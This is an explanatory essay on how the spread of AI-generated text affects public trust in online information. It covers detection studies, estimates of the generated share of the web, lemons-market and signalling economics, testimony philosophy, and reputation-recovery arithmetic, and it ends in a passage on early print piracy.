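# Public trust in online information as generated text spreads, and whether honesty can restore it

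## What trust in online text means and how much text is now generated

Trust in online text is a reader's willingness to rely on a text or its source without checking. Nearly everyone who uses the web does this daily because checking is slow. Someone who looks up a tax deadline, for example, usually reads one page and acts on it. For most of the web's history, that reader could assume that a person had written the page, though not always an honest or competent one. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns to write from huge quantities of text). Since then, anyone has been able to produce fluent prose on almost any subject in seconds, and the page seldom shows who or what wrote it.

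Trustworthiness is how reliable the source or text actually is, regardless of what readers think of it. Suppose two websites give the dose of a fever medicine for children. A hospital pharmacist checks the hospital's page every month, but parents pass over it because it looks dated. A rival page looks modern but gives the wrong dose. Parents trust the hospital too little and the rival too much, so a general rise or fall in trust would help some families and hurt others. The sensible aim is for readers to trust each page according to its reliability, which sometimes means trusting it less.

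A text's provenance is who or what wrote it and who checked it. A model can summarise a court ruling correctly and a reporter can invent a quotation, so provenance does not establish whether a text is true, although people often treat it as a stand-in for truth. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from the websites of some 1,500 American newspapers through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from patterns of wording whether an AI model wrote a text. They then checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quote or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Provenance was clearly informative in this sample, but it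 was a poor substitute for checking, since most of the AI-labelled articles had no such claim and a few of the human-labelled ones did.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. It found no significant correlation between how much AI text each month's websites contained and how many factual errors they had, although most of the American adults surveyed believed that AI text was exposing them to more falsehoods. The null result deserves some caution because it rests on 33 monthly averages across varied websites, which can easily hide a difference that would appear in a comparison of individual articles.

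Honesty also takes several forms, and a publisher can practise one while neglecting the others. Disclosure is an author's or publisher's statement that AI was used. It tells readers how a text was produced but does not guarantee that the text is accurate. Correction means admitting and fixing an error in the content, whoever or whatever introduced it. A publisher can also keep a promise about its future conduct, such as having an editor read every article before publication, but readers can judge this only after months or years. Disclosure is the easiest of the three to count, and it is rare. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed any use of AI.

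### How much text is generated

Generated text here means text that an AI model wrote wholly or mostly. Much of the public discussion of its spread goes back to *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite. Graphite randomly sampled English-language articles dated January 2020 to May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives the sample size as 65,000 articles, while Graphite's own page now gives 43,000. Surfer's AI detector scored each article in 500-word chunks, and Graphite classed an article as generated if the detector attributed more than half of its content to AI. By this rule, the generated share rose from about 5% before ChatGPT's release to 39% a year after it, and passed half in November 2024.

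Graphite repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 55,400 articles, averaging the results of three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the generated share at 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The new figures are about three percentage points lower than the old ones but show the same steep rise, followed by a plateau near one half from early 2025.

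Detectors make mistakes, and the mistakes matter far more at the start of that curve than at the end. Surfer's detector flagged 4.2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, and it missed 0.6% of the articles that Graphite generated as a test. The standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate).

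Correcting for the detector's errors reduces a flagged share of 5% to under 1%, so the "about 5%" at the start is nearly all error. A flagged share of 50% falls only to 48%. The correction assumes that the detector errs as often on the real web as on the test articles, which Graphite generated from simple prompts.

The most careful academic estimate so far comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They treated every page archived before 2022 as human-written, which let them measure false alarms on ordinary webpages by language, length and type of site. False alarms were much more common than laboratory tests had suggested. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram set to wrongly flag 1% of human test texts, flagged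 4.5% of the early English-only pages and 28.5% of the early pages that mixed English with another language. Using a statistical model that combined these rates with the rates at which detectors miss AI text in benchmark collections, they estimated that about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

The second detector, meant as an independent check, was barely better than chance on real webpages, so this estimate relies heavily on the first. In languages other than English, the first detector caught only 36% of the AI text in the benchmark. The sample also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, as well as most social media.

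The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) used the same archive and the same open detector but found a much lower share. Only 10% of English-language pages in the July 2026 snapshot showed significant signs of AI authorship. Part of the gap comes from Pew's strict cut-off, which flagged only around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also did not adjust upwards for AI text that the detector missed. It is unclear whether these choices can explain a threefold difference. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those are not a random subset.

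| Count | Texts sampled | Date of figure | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 49.9%, mostly AI |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites | First half of 2025 | About 35%, written or assisted |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10%, written or edited |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | About 24%, written or edited |
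| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9.1%, wholly or partly AI |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what each team counted. Graphite looked at new articles, whereas Visokay and Pew looked at everything in the archive, including pages unchanged since before language models could write. This also helps explain why Graphite found a plateau while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. Even if the generated share of new articles stays constant, the share of all pages will keep rising as new articles accumulate. That alone would not speed up the rise, so some of the acceleration probably comes from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as the websites of small businesses.

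Mixed authorship is a harder problem because there may be no right answer. The computer scientist Stefano Soatto told Axios that the relation between human and AI writing is "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy" (quoted in University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). One journalist might have a model tidy three paragraphs, while another has it draft the whole article and then edits the draft. Both have used AI, and a count has to classify both articles. Of the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues flagged, 42.7% were mixed, and the detector could not identify what the AI had contributed. Graphite did not test how its detectors handle AI drafts that a person has edited, which its researchers suspect may be even more common than unedited AI articles.

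A typical reader probably meets less generated text than the headline of "half" suggests, because the share of published text that is generated differs from the share of text people read. Readers probably meet more of it on obscure sites, where they can't rely on a familiar name. UTS also reports a separate Graphite study of search results, which found that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated and that 82% of those retrieved by ChatGPT and Perplexity were human-written. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the least central, which is mostly small firms and personal sites. The figure was about 6% for government and university addresses. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7%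 of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Links and search rankings are only proxies for attention, and none of these teams measured what people read.

### How well readers and detectors recognise it

Untrained readers mostly cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy clearly above the 50% expected from guessing in only 2 of 24 results on text. This tally is slightly harsh because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so two raters who spotted AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as a clear success. But the larger studies also cluster near chance, and *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* cites earlier experiments that found accuracy of 50%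 to 52% among 4,600 participants judging self-descriptions and, in another study, about 55% even after training. Alertness may help, since in one small experiment in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those without the warning.

Practice seems to help people recognize AI text a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI. Five of them frequently used language models for writing but had no special training, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The group was small and the AI articles came from models that are now about two years old, so it is unclear whether such readers would do as well on text from late-2026 models.

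Software has meanwhile become very accurate at telling fully AI-written texts from human ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on some 36,000 documents. The current version of Pangram and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.) Results were worse where a model had rewritten or polished a person's text. On these, the best model in a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose 81% of the time. Some of the texts counted as AI in this category differ from the human original in about 2% of their words, so the definition of AI text is unclear here as well.

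Writers can still hide their use of AI some of the time. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. All three caught almost everything that models wrote from a plain request. When Epoch gave the models five passages by one author and asked for an imitation, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of those of scientific writing. Two of the detectors flagged no human passages, and the third, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 4%, mostly fiction.

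Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) tested how well readers judge truth. Its 89 participants were shown ten real South African news articles and ten false versions that OpenAI's model GPT-4o had made from them, and rated them from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). On average, the ratings were off by 52% of the maximum possible error, slightly worse than the 50% that would result from choosing the middle of the scale every time. Converted back into average ratings, the false articles scored about 3.4 and the true ones about 3.3. A detector might have separated the true articles from the false ones, because every false article in the study came from a model and every true one from a newsroom,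 which is not the case on the open web.

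## Why text of unclear origin lowers trust in all text

Readers who cannot tell a careful text from a careless one have to judge both by the average. Economists call this pooling, and it can hurt honest authors whose own work has not changed at all. An invented example shows how. Suppose that text a person has checked is right 95% of the time, that unchecked generated text is right 70% of the time, and that the two look the same. When 5% of texts are generated, the chance that any given text is right is

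0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%,

or about 94%. When half are generated, it falls to 82.5%. A reader who needs to be 90% sure could rely on any of these texts before and should now rely on none of them, including the half that still deserve it.

Each extra percentage point of generated text lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, but that reader stops relying on the text once the generated share passes 20%. Someone choosing a film needs far less certainty and may never notice the change. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, shows where such a cut-off comes from. If a reader gains V from using a correct text and loses D from using a wrong one, trusting without checking is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least D ÷ (V + D). A reader with a 90% cut-off therefore loses nine times as much from a wrong text as they gain from a correct one.

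The reader can also check the text. Suppose checking takes effort equal to 70% of the value of a correct answer and always reveals an error. If 5% of texts are generated, the reader does best to trust the text without checking. If 50% are generated, checking is better than either trusting or ignoring the text, so the reader checks everything, including honest work. The reader still uses the text but trusts it less.

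The example divides text by whether someone checked it, not by who or what wrote it. A careless human writer lowers the average just as a careless user of ChatGPT does, and the web had plenty of careless writers before 2022. Language models made plausible unchecked text very easy to produce, so there can be much more of it.

### Why careful authors may stop

The argument so far assumes that honest writers keep publishing. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when sellers of good products can leave a market, using the example of used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs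 too.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, the only cars on offer are those worth less than p to their owners, and their average quality is p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth three quarters of p, so nobody buys. Akerlof counts this lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of whatever cheated buyers lose.

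Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies the same reasoning to work that takes years of learning. Once evaluators stop distinguishing careful work from generated work, every piece earns the average value of the pool. To continue the invented example, suppose an article earns a dollar for each percentage point of accuracy that readers expect, and a checked article costs $85 to produce. If 5% of articles are generated, the careful author earns $93.75 per article and makes a profit. If half are generated, the author earns $82.50 and loses money on each one. If careful authors then give up, earnings fall towards $70, which still easily covers the cost of generating an article.

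Online text differs from used cars in ways that should slow this down. Most pages are free to read, and many careful authors don't write for money. A hospital, for example, publishes medicine doses because patients need them. An unpublished article is also of little use to anyone, whereas the owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling it. The pressure is probably greatest on sites that earn their money from strangers' clicks.

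Cao's cases mostly show that checking has become harder, an earlier step in the argument than authors leaving. For example, cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI-generated, and the share of valid reports fell to roughly 5%. The maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026, so honest bug hunters lost their reward too. Cao also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but this may be because employers are replacing those workers, not because they can't judge the quality of their work.

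Careful authors can also stay and take less care. In Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes*, the essayist Talia Barnes imagines an office where the manager's congratulations have obviously come from a chatbot. The staff start to suspect one another's messages, then begin to use the chatbot themselves, since nobody else seems to be making an effort. The story is hypothetical, but it illustrates how authors differ from car owners, who can only sell or keep the car. Authors can decide how much work to put into each text.

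### Fluent prose as a lost signal

An honest author will naturally look for a way to stand out. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this can work, using education as the example. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker ½, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Since the extra pay is 1, more able workers will get the y units if y is less than 2, and less able workers won't if y is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups.

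The education in this example teaches nothing useful and works as a signal only because it costs one group more than the other. More generally, a costly signal separates honest authors from imitators only if honest authors gain more from it than it costs them, while imitators would gain less than it costs them.

Fluent prose used to be a weak signal of this kind. Someone who understood a subject could write a clear page about it in an evening, while someone who didn't had to learn it first or pay a person who had. Language models have removed most of that difference. In Spence's example, if imitators could also get a unit of education for ½, no requirement would work, because any level worth getting for honest workers would be worth getting for everyone. A tool that cut the cost of education tenfold for both groups would do less harm in principle, since employers could require ten times as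 much of it. Readers can't raise their requirements for prose in the same way, because it can only get so polished.

Some evidence suggests that this signal has broken down in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector to find abstracts with signs of AI help, and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Among preprints from 2023 onwards, more complex writing went with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if the abstract showed no signs of AI help, but a lower chance if it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

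This doesn't establish that AI caused the change, because researchers with weaker results may have been quicker to use it, and the detector probably missed authors who edited heavily. Complex writing also isn't necessarily good writing. But a reviewer who can't tell which papers had AI help can no longer treat complex prose as a sign of careful work. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar change in job applications. Once workers used an AI writing tool, a stronger written application was no longer a sign of greater effort.

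Fluency was not a fair signal, however, because it reflected an author's first language as well as their care. After taking up AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on the repository, compared with 24% to 46% more for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If writing in English had been holding back good research, readers gain something when they stop judging papers by their polish.

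Readers gain only if they stop counting polished writing as a sign of quality. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models a journal whose reviewers are somewhat swayed by good writing. This does little harm while polish is hard to produce. Once polish takes almost no effort, the reviewers reward something every author can produce, and under some conditions the journal goes from useful to harmful even though its reviewers behave exactly as before.

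Spence's condition also applies to the simplest form of honesty, saying "a person wrote and checked this". A liar can write that sentence as easily as an honest author can, so by itself it doesn't help readers tell them apart. It can help if a liar is likely to suffer for it later. Spence says of his own essay that readers who expect an author to be around for a long time have some reason to think the author is reporting accurately now in order to be believed later. An author who expects to publish once and disappear has no such incentive.

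### What sorting costs readers

When every text is fluent, readers cannot tell whether one is worth reading until they have spent time on it. Most will not do this for thousands of unknown authors, and a sensible shortcut is to read people they already know.

In Kuhle's model, each author has a reputation, meaning the probability that their papers are correct, and readers have a fixed amount of attention for checking. They ignore authors with low reputations, check those in the middle, and trust those at the top. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, and the range of reputations that readers check narrows from both ends. In the limit, readers check almost nothing. They believe every author above a fixed reputation and ignore the rest.

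The spread of easily produced text therefore lowers trust unevenly. An honest newcomer loses readers altogether, while an established author may gain trust that nobody has tested. Kuhle points to an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same economics paper under different names. Rejection was recommended by 23% of referees when the paper carried only a Nobel laureate's name, 48% when it carried no name, and 65% when it carried only a junior co-author's name. Referees evidently relied on reputation before language models could write papers, and the model predicts that they will rely on it more.

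The prediction depends on how much effort checking takes. If AI reduces that effort faster than it reduces the effort of writing, the middle band widens, so readers look at unknown authors again and check famous ones. The model also holds reputations fixed, but a real author would presumably lose some standing if readers caught them in a bad error.

Cao describes the reader's choice with a similar rule. Checking is worthwhile when the reliability of the check, multiplied by the difference in value between good and bad work, is at least as great as the effort required. This helps explain why people miss errors they could easily find. In one examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had overlooked. Looking up one reference takes a minute, but looking up every reference in every submission takes far longer. Judges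 have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, and according to Cao, lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because they lose more by not checking.

### Whether anyone stands behind the words

The argument so far treats a text as an instrument with an error rate. Philosophers have usually treated it as testimony, something one person tells another, and they disagree about when a hearer may believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, while non-reductionists have trouble explaining why a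 reader who believes an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website seems gullible.

Generated text makes the blogger's case much more common. This changes little for a reductionist, who thinks readers never had much justification for believing an anonymous page. It could change a lot for a non-reductionist, because knowing that many such pages come from a model and that nobody has checked them may itself be a reason to doubt anonymous pages, including those written by honest strangers.

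*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, argues that generated text lacks the accountability of a person's assertion, even when the words are the same. People who assert something put their reputation behind it. Others can ask what they meant, trace the claim back to whoever first made it, and trust them less next time if it was wrong. Someone who pastes in a model's answer offers none of this, so TsviBT thinks nobody should share such text as if a person had written it. The objection would hold however clever models became, and even if they turned out to have minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it.

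Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, asserting a claim means taking on a duty to defend it with reasons, and only someone whom others can hold responsible can do that. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, so its output can justify a belief only where a person accepts responsibility for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, likewise argue that an asserter must be open to sanction and that language models are not. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) agrees that models do not assert things but argues that they can pass on knowledge in another way.

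The main reply is that readers can judge a text on its merits. If a computer has checked a proof, it hardly matters who or what found it. The same goes for code that runs, or for forecasts from a system that has often beaten human experts. People sensibly rely on a thermometer with a good record, even though they can't blame it for a wrong reading. And if a model explained a researcher's results more clearly and accurately than the researcher could, readers would be better off with the model's version, though they might still want to know where it came from.

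This reply seems right wherever readers can test the text or know the record of the system that produced it. It is much weaker for personal stories, obscure observations, and expert judgements on questions that outsiders can't assess, which are the cases TsviBT has most in mind. In those cases, readers have little basis for trust except the person who wrote the text. A model's account of living through a flood may be accurate in every detail and still not be evidence of anything, because it isn't a report from someone who was there.

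Most real cases fall between the extremes, and TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person reworks the text. But the amount of rewriting may be the wrong measure, since an editor could check every sentence of a generated article and find nothing to correct. Butlin and Viebahn allow for this when they note that people can use AI to produce assertions on their own behalf. On that view, the better measure is whether an identifiable person answers for the text. A named editor who vouches for a generated article gives readers someone to question and blame, which an anonymous human author does not. Akerlof made a similar point about brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time.

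### When distrust of everything would be rational

Ferrara (2026) takes the argument furthest in *The Generative AI Paradox*, suggesting that societies may rationally move towards discounting digital evidence altogether as generated material spreads and becomes harder to recognise. The claim covers images, sound and video as well as text, including everyday documents such as receipts, invoices and emails. Honest people would then have to spend more time and money establishing what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". It would also become easier for guilty people to dismiss true evidence as fake. The paper is conceptual and has no formal model, which leaves open the conditions under which such a broad discount would be rational.

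Text of unclear origin would lower trust in all digital evidence only if readers treated all of it as equally doubtful. In practice, they can often see that a page belongs to a hospital or newspaper they know, and they may value such sources more as the origin of other online text becomes less clear. Ferrara expects people to rely increasingly on authenticated channels, and recommends that institutions trust documents for the process that produced them rather than for how they look. Authenticated channels are digital too, so if people move to them, they will discount material without a known source, which is much less than all digital evidence.

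Readers can also discount a text without disregarding it, because a text that is right 82.5% of the time is still informative. Suppose two texts from the half-generated pool agree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and the reader has no other information, the chance that they are right is about 96%, which is enough for a reader with a standard of 90%.

Following the majority is less reliable when texts are not independent, and texts from the same model may share its mistakes. Kuhle works out the extreme case, in which every generated text on a question gives the same answer. With the accuracies from the invented example and half of all texts generated, only 47.5% of texts are correct when the model is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. Someone who follows the majority is then right 70% of the time, less often than someone who picks a single text at random. The majority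 starts to be wrong whenever the model is wrong once about 47% of texts are generated. This result is quite fragile, because the majority would be right again if one generated text in ten came from independent work as good as the careful authors'.

The accuracy of generated text matters even more. If unchecked generated text were right 85% of the time instead of 70%, the half-and-half pool would just meet the 90% standard. If it were right 97% of the time, each additional generated text would raise the average, and readers who avoided such text would be making a mistake. Cao argues that better models make matters worse because their output is harder to tell from careful human work. That may well be true for careful authors' incomes. But if better models are also more accurate, and not just more polished, readers who only want correct information have less need to tell the two apart.

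Finally, readers would have to know roughly how much of what they read is generated. Suppose the true share is 10% but a reader believes it is half. The average text is then right 92.5% of the time, well above the reader's standard, but the reader rejects it because they overestimate the generated share. Counts of generated text on the web in 2026 range from a tenth of English-language pages to half of new articles, and nobody has measured its share of what people actually read. A reader could reason correctly about pooling and still trust text far too little or too much because they started from the wrong share.

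## The argument that trust falls and regrows gradually

Few readers know what share of online text is generated, and most judge a website by how well it has served them before. The argument that trust changes gradually starts from this habit. If readers learn how reliable a source is from repeated experience, a single article will only slightly change their trust in a source with a long record. Trust in a website that starts publishing careless generated text will then sink over months, and it will recover just as gradually once the website improves. An honest publisher could win readers back by being accurate for long enough.

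### Counting good and bad experiences

The simplest model defines trust as the share of a reader's experiences with a source that were good:

trust = good ÷ (good + bad).

A reader who found 90 of a website's last 100 articles accurate gives the next one a 90% chance of being accurate. One more inaccurate article lowers that to 90 in 101, or 89.1%.

Now let a source with trust level p produce bad evidence of weight w, where an ordinary error weighs 1. After n more accurate articles, the good share is (good + n) ÷ (good + bad + w + n). To find when trust is back at p, set this equal to p. The earlier good experiences were p times the earlier total, so those terms cancel and leave n = p·w + p·n, which gives

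n = w·p ÷ (1 − p).

At p = 0.9, it takes 9 accurate articles to offset an ordinary error. A lie that the reader counts as ten errors takes 90, which is three months of reading at one article a day and almost two years at one a week. At p = 0.99, the same lie takes 990 articles to offset.

The number of accurate articles a source needs to regain its earlier score does not depend on the length of its record, though a longer record makes the initial drop smaller. If a lie counts as ten inaccurate articles, a source with 90 accurate articles out of 100 falls from 90% to 82%, while a source with 9 out of 10 falls from 90% to 45%. Both then need 90 accurate articles to return to 90%.

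The formula also assumes that every article after the lie is accurate. If only a share q of them are, the number needed rises to w·p ÷ (q − p). A source that is now right 95% of the time needs 180 articles to make up for the lie. To recover fully, a source has to be more accurate than it was before the lie, because one that only returns to its old 90% approaches its former level of trust without ever reaching it.

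Online marketplaces use similar arithmetic to rate strangers. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) add one imaginary good experience and one imaginary bad one to each record. A seller with seven good reports and one bad one then scores 80%, and a newcomer starts at 50%. A newcomer reaches 90% after eight good reports, but a known liar may need 90 to get back there. This gives the liar a reason to adopt a new name, which a website can do in minutes. Jøsang and Ismail acknowledge this problem. Readers who expect it will initially rate strangers well below 50%, so honest newcomers will need longer to earn the same trust.

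### Forgetting old evidence

As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, plain counting assumes that a source's reliability never changes. If a newspaper dismisses its editors and publishes whatever a chatbot writes, its articles from five years ago are poor evidence about tomorrow's. Jøsang and Ismail allow for such changes by multiplying the weight of all earlier experiences by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 1 the reader forgets nothing, and with a factor of 0 only the latest experience counts.

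With a forgetting factor of 0.98, even a long record weighs only as much as 50 recent articles. A lie of weight ten then lowers trust from 90% to about 75%, and it takes 51 accurate articles to restore it. A reader who forgets nothing would need 90. With a factor of 0.95, trust falls to 59% but recovers after 34 accurate articles. Faster forgetting therefore makes the initial loss of trust larger and the recovery shorter.

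Forgetting helps dishonest sources as much as reformed ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. A publisher could likewise earn trust with a year of careful articles, publish one profitable fabrication, and wait for readers to forget. Readers therefore have good reason to be slow to trust a publisher that has lied, even after a run of accurate work, though this makes recovery harder for publishers who have really changed.

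### Why recovery may be slower or fail

One reason to count a lie as ten errors is that a lie reveals more about its author than a slip does. Suppose honest publishers print an invented quotation in one article in a thousand, and dishonest ones in one article in ten. A reader who finds an invented quotation should multiply the odds that the publisher is dishonest by 100. An article without one improves the odds of honesty by only 11%, because dishonest publishers also print mostly genuine quotations, so it takes 45 such articles to cancel one fabrication. A typing error, which both kinds of publisher make about equally often, would hardly change the odds.

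Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued more generally that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about the management of a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust, and how strongly. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had much stronger effects than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The one piece of good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

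The students were predicting their own reactions, and the good and bad items were not equally informative. Part of the asymmetry also follows from simple arithmetic. For a source with 90 accurate articles out of 100, another accurate article adds 0.1 percentage points of trust, while an error removes 0.9. For a source with only 10 accurate articles out of 100, another accurate article instead has nine times the effect of an error.

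Studies of distrusted industries are therefore a better test of whether people give bad news extra weight. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people about genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion was already largely unfavourable. Bad news still had the greater effect, contrary to what plain counting predicts. This may be because people gave more weight to news that fitted what they already believed. In two surveys reported in *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) also found that people's existing trust in an industry mattered, as well as whether the news was good or bad. If that holds for publishers, one with some goodwill left after an error should recover faster than the formula suggests, and one with none should recover more slowly.

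*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), a wider review of psychology, likewise concluded that bad impressions form faster than good ones and are harder to correct. But people may also keep a bad impression simply because they stop collecting evidence. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell (2005) observes that people tend to avoid those they think badly of. Someone who wrongly trusts a bad source keeps using it and eventually finds out, while someone who wrongly distrusts a good source leaves and never learns otherwise. If a website is accurate 90% of the time and readers abandon any site whose first article misleads them, one reader in ten will go on thinking badly of it.

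This changes what the formula means in practice, because the 90 accurate articles count only if the reader sees them. A reader who now opens one in ten of a site's articles will not have seen 90 until the site has published 900, and a reader who has left the site will not see any.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested this idea by having participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game played for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many strangers would honour their trust. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. None of the strangers had cheated the participants beforehand, so the experiment shows how unfounded distrust persists, which is an easier problem than restoring trust after a lie.

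Denrell's argument also implies that a bad impression of someone is more likely to change when people keep meeting them anyway. A large newspaper has some chance of regaining a reader's trust this way, because its articles turn up in search results and in messages from friends. A reader who has been misled once by an obscure website will probably not visit it again.

Recovery can also stall because readers don't notice that a source has improved. A parent who looks up a medicine dose rarely gets proof later that the figure was right. In the experiment by Schlippe and colleagues, readers rated false news articles slightly higher than true ones, so they could not have relied on their own impressions to track a source's accuracy. In such cases, trust depends on how reliable a source appears, and better checking may not increase it until readers can see that checking.

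### When trust changes suddenly

If readers can't see most errors, a source can keep a good reputation for years while its real record gets worse. A scandal then corrects that reputation all at once. Suppose readers believe that 95 of a reporter's 100 articles were sound, and an inquiry finds that 30 of those 95 contained invented material. Trust falls from 95% to 65% in a day, and getting back to 95% takes another 600 accurate articles. The counting model allows for this sudden drop, because it predicts gradual decline only when evidence arrives gradually, and a scandal often reveals many errors at once.

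Authors can also cause sudden change. The careful authors in the earlier example, who spend $85 on an article, cover their costs until 40% of articles are generated, so average accuracy declines slowly until then. Beyond that point they start to leave, and the average can drop quickly from 85% towards 70%.

This collapse would persist even if its cause were removed, because a careful author who came back alone would earn about $70 for an article that cost $85. Careful authors would have to return together, in large enough numbers to write 60% of all articles, or find a way for readers to recognise their work. However, this conclusion rests on invented figures. Real authors' costs vary, and some are paid whether or not readers trust them, so they would probably leave at different times, making the fall less abrupt.

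### How printed books became credible

Readers have faced text of uncertain origin before. According to the historian Adrian Johns, piracy was so common in the early centuries of print that any book was difficult to trust. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* (1998), he writes that by about 1525, unauthorised versions of Martin Luther's German Bible were appearing at ninety times the rate of authorised ones. Even authorised printers did not feel bound to copy an author's words exactly. Authors who wanted control had to supervise the printing, and readers had to work out how much of a book its named author had written. People at the time called many practices piratical, including plagiarism and libel, according to Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book*, a review of Johns's longer study.

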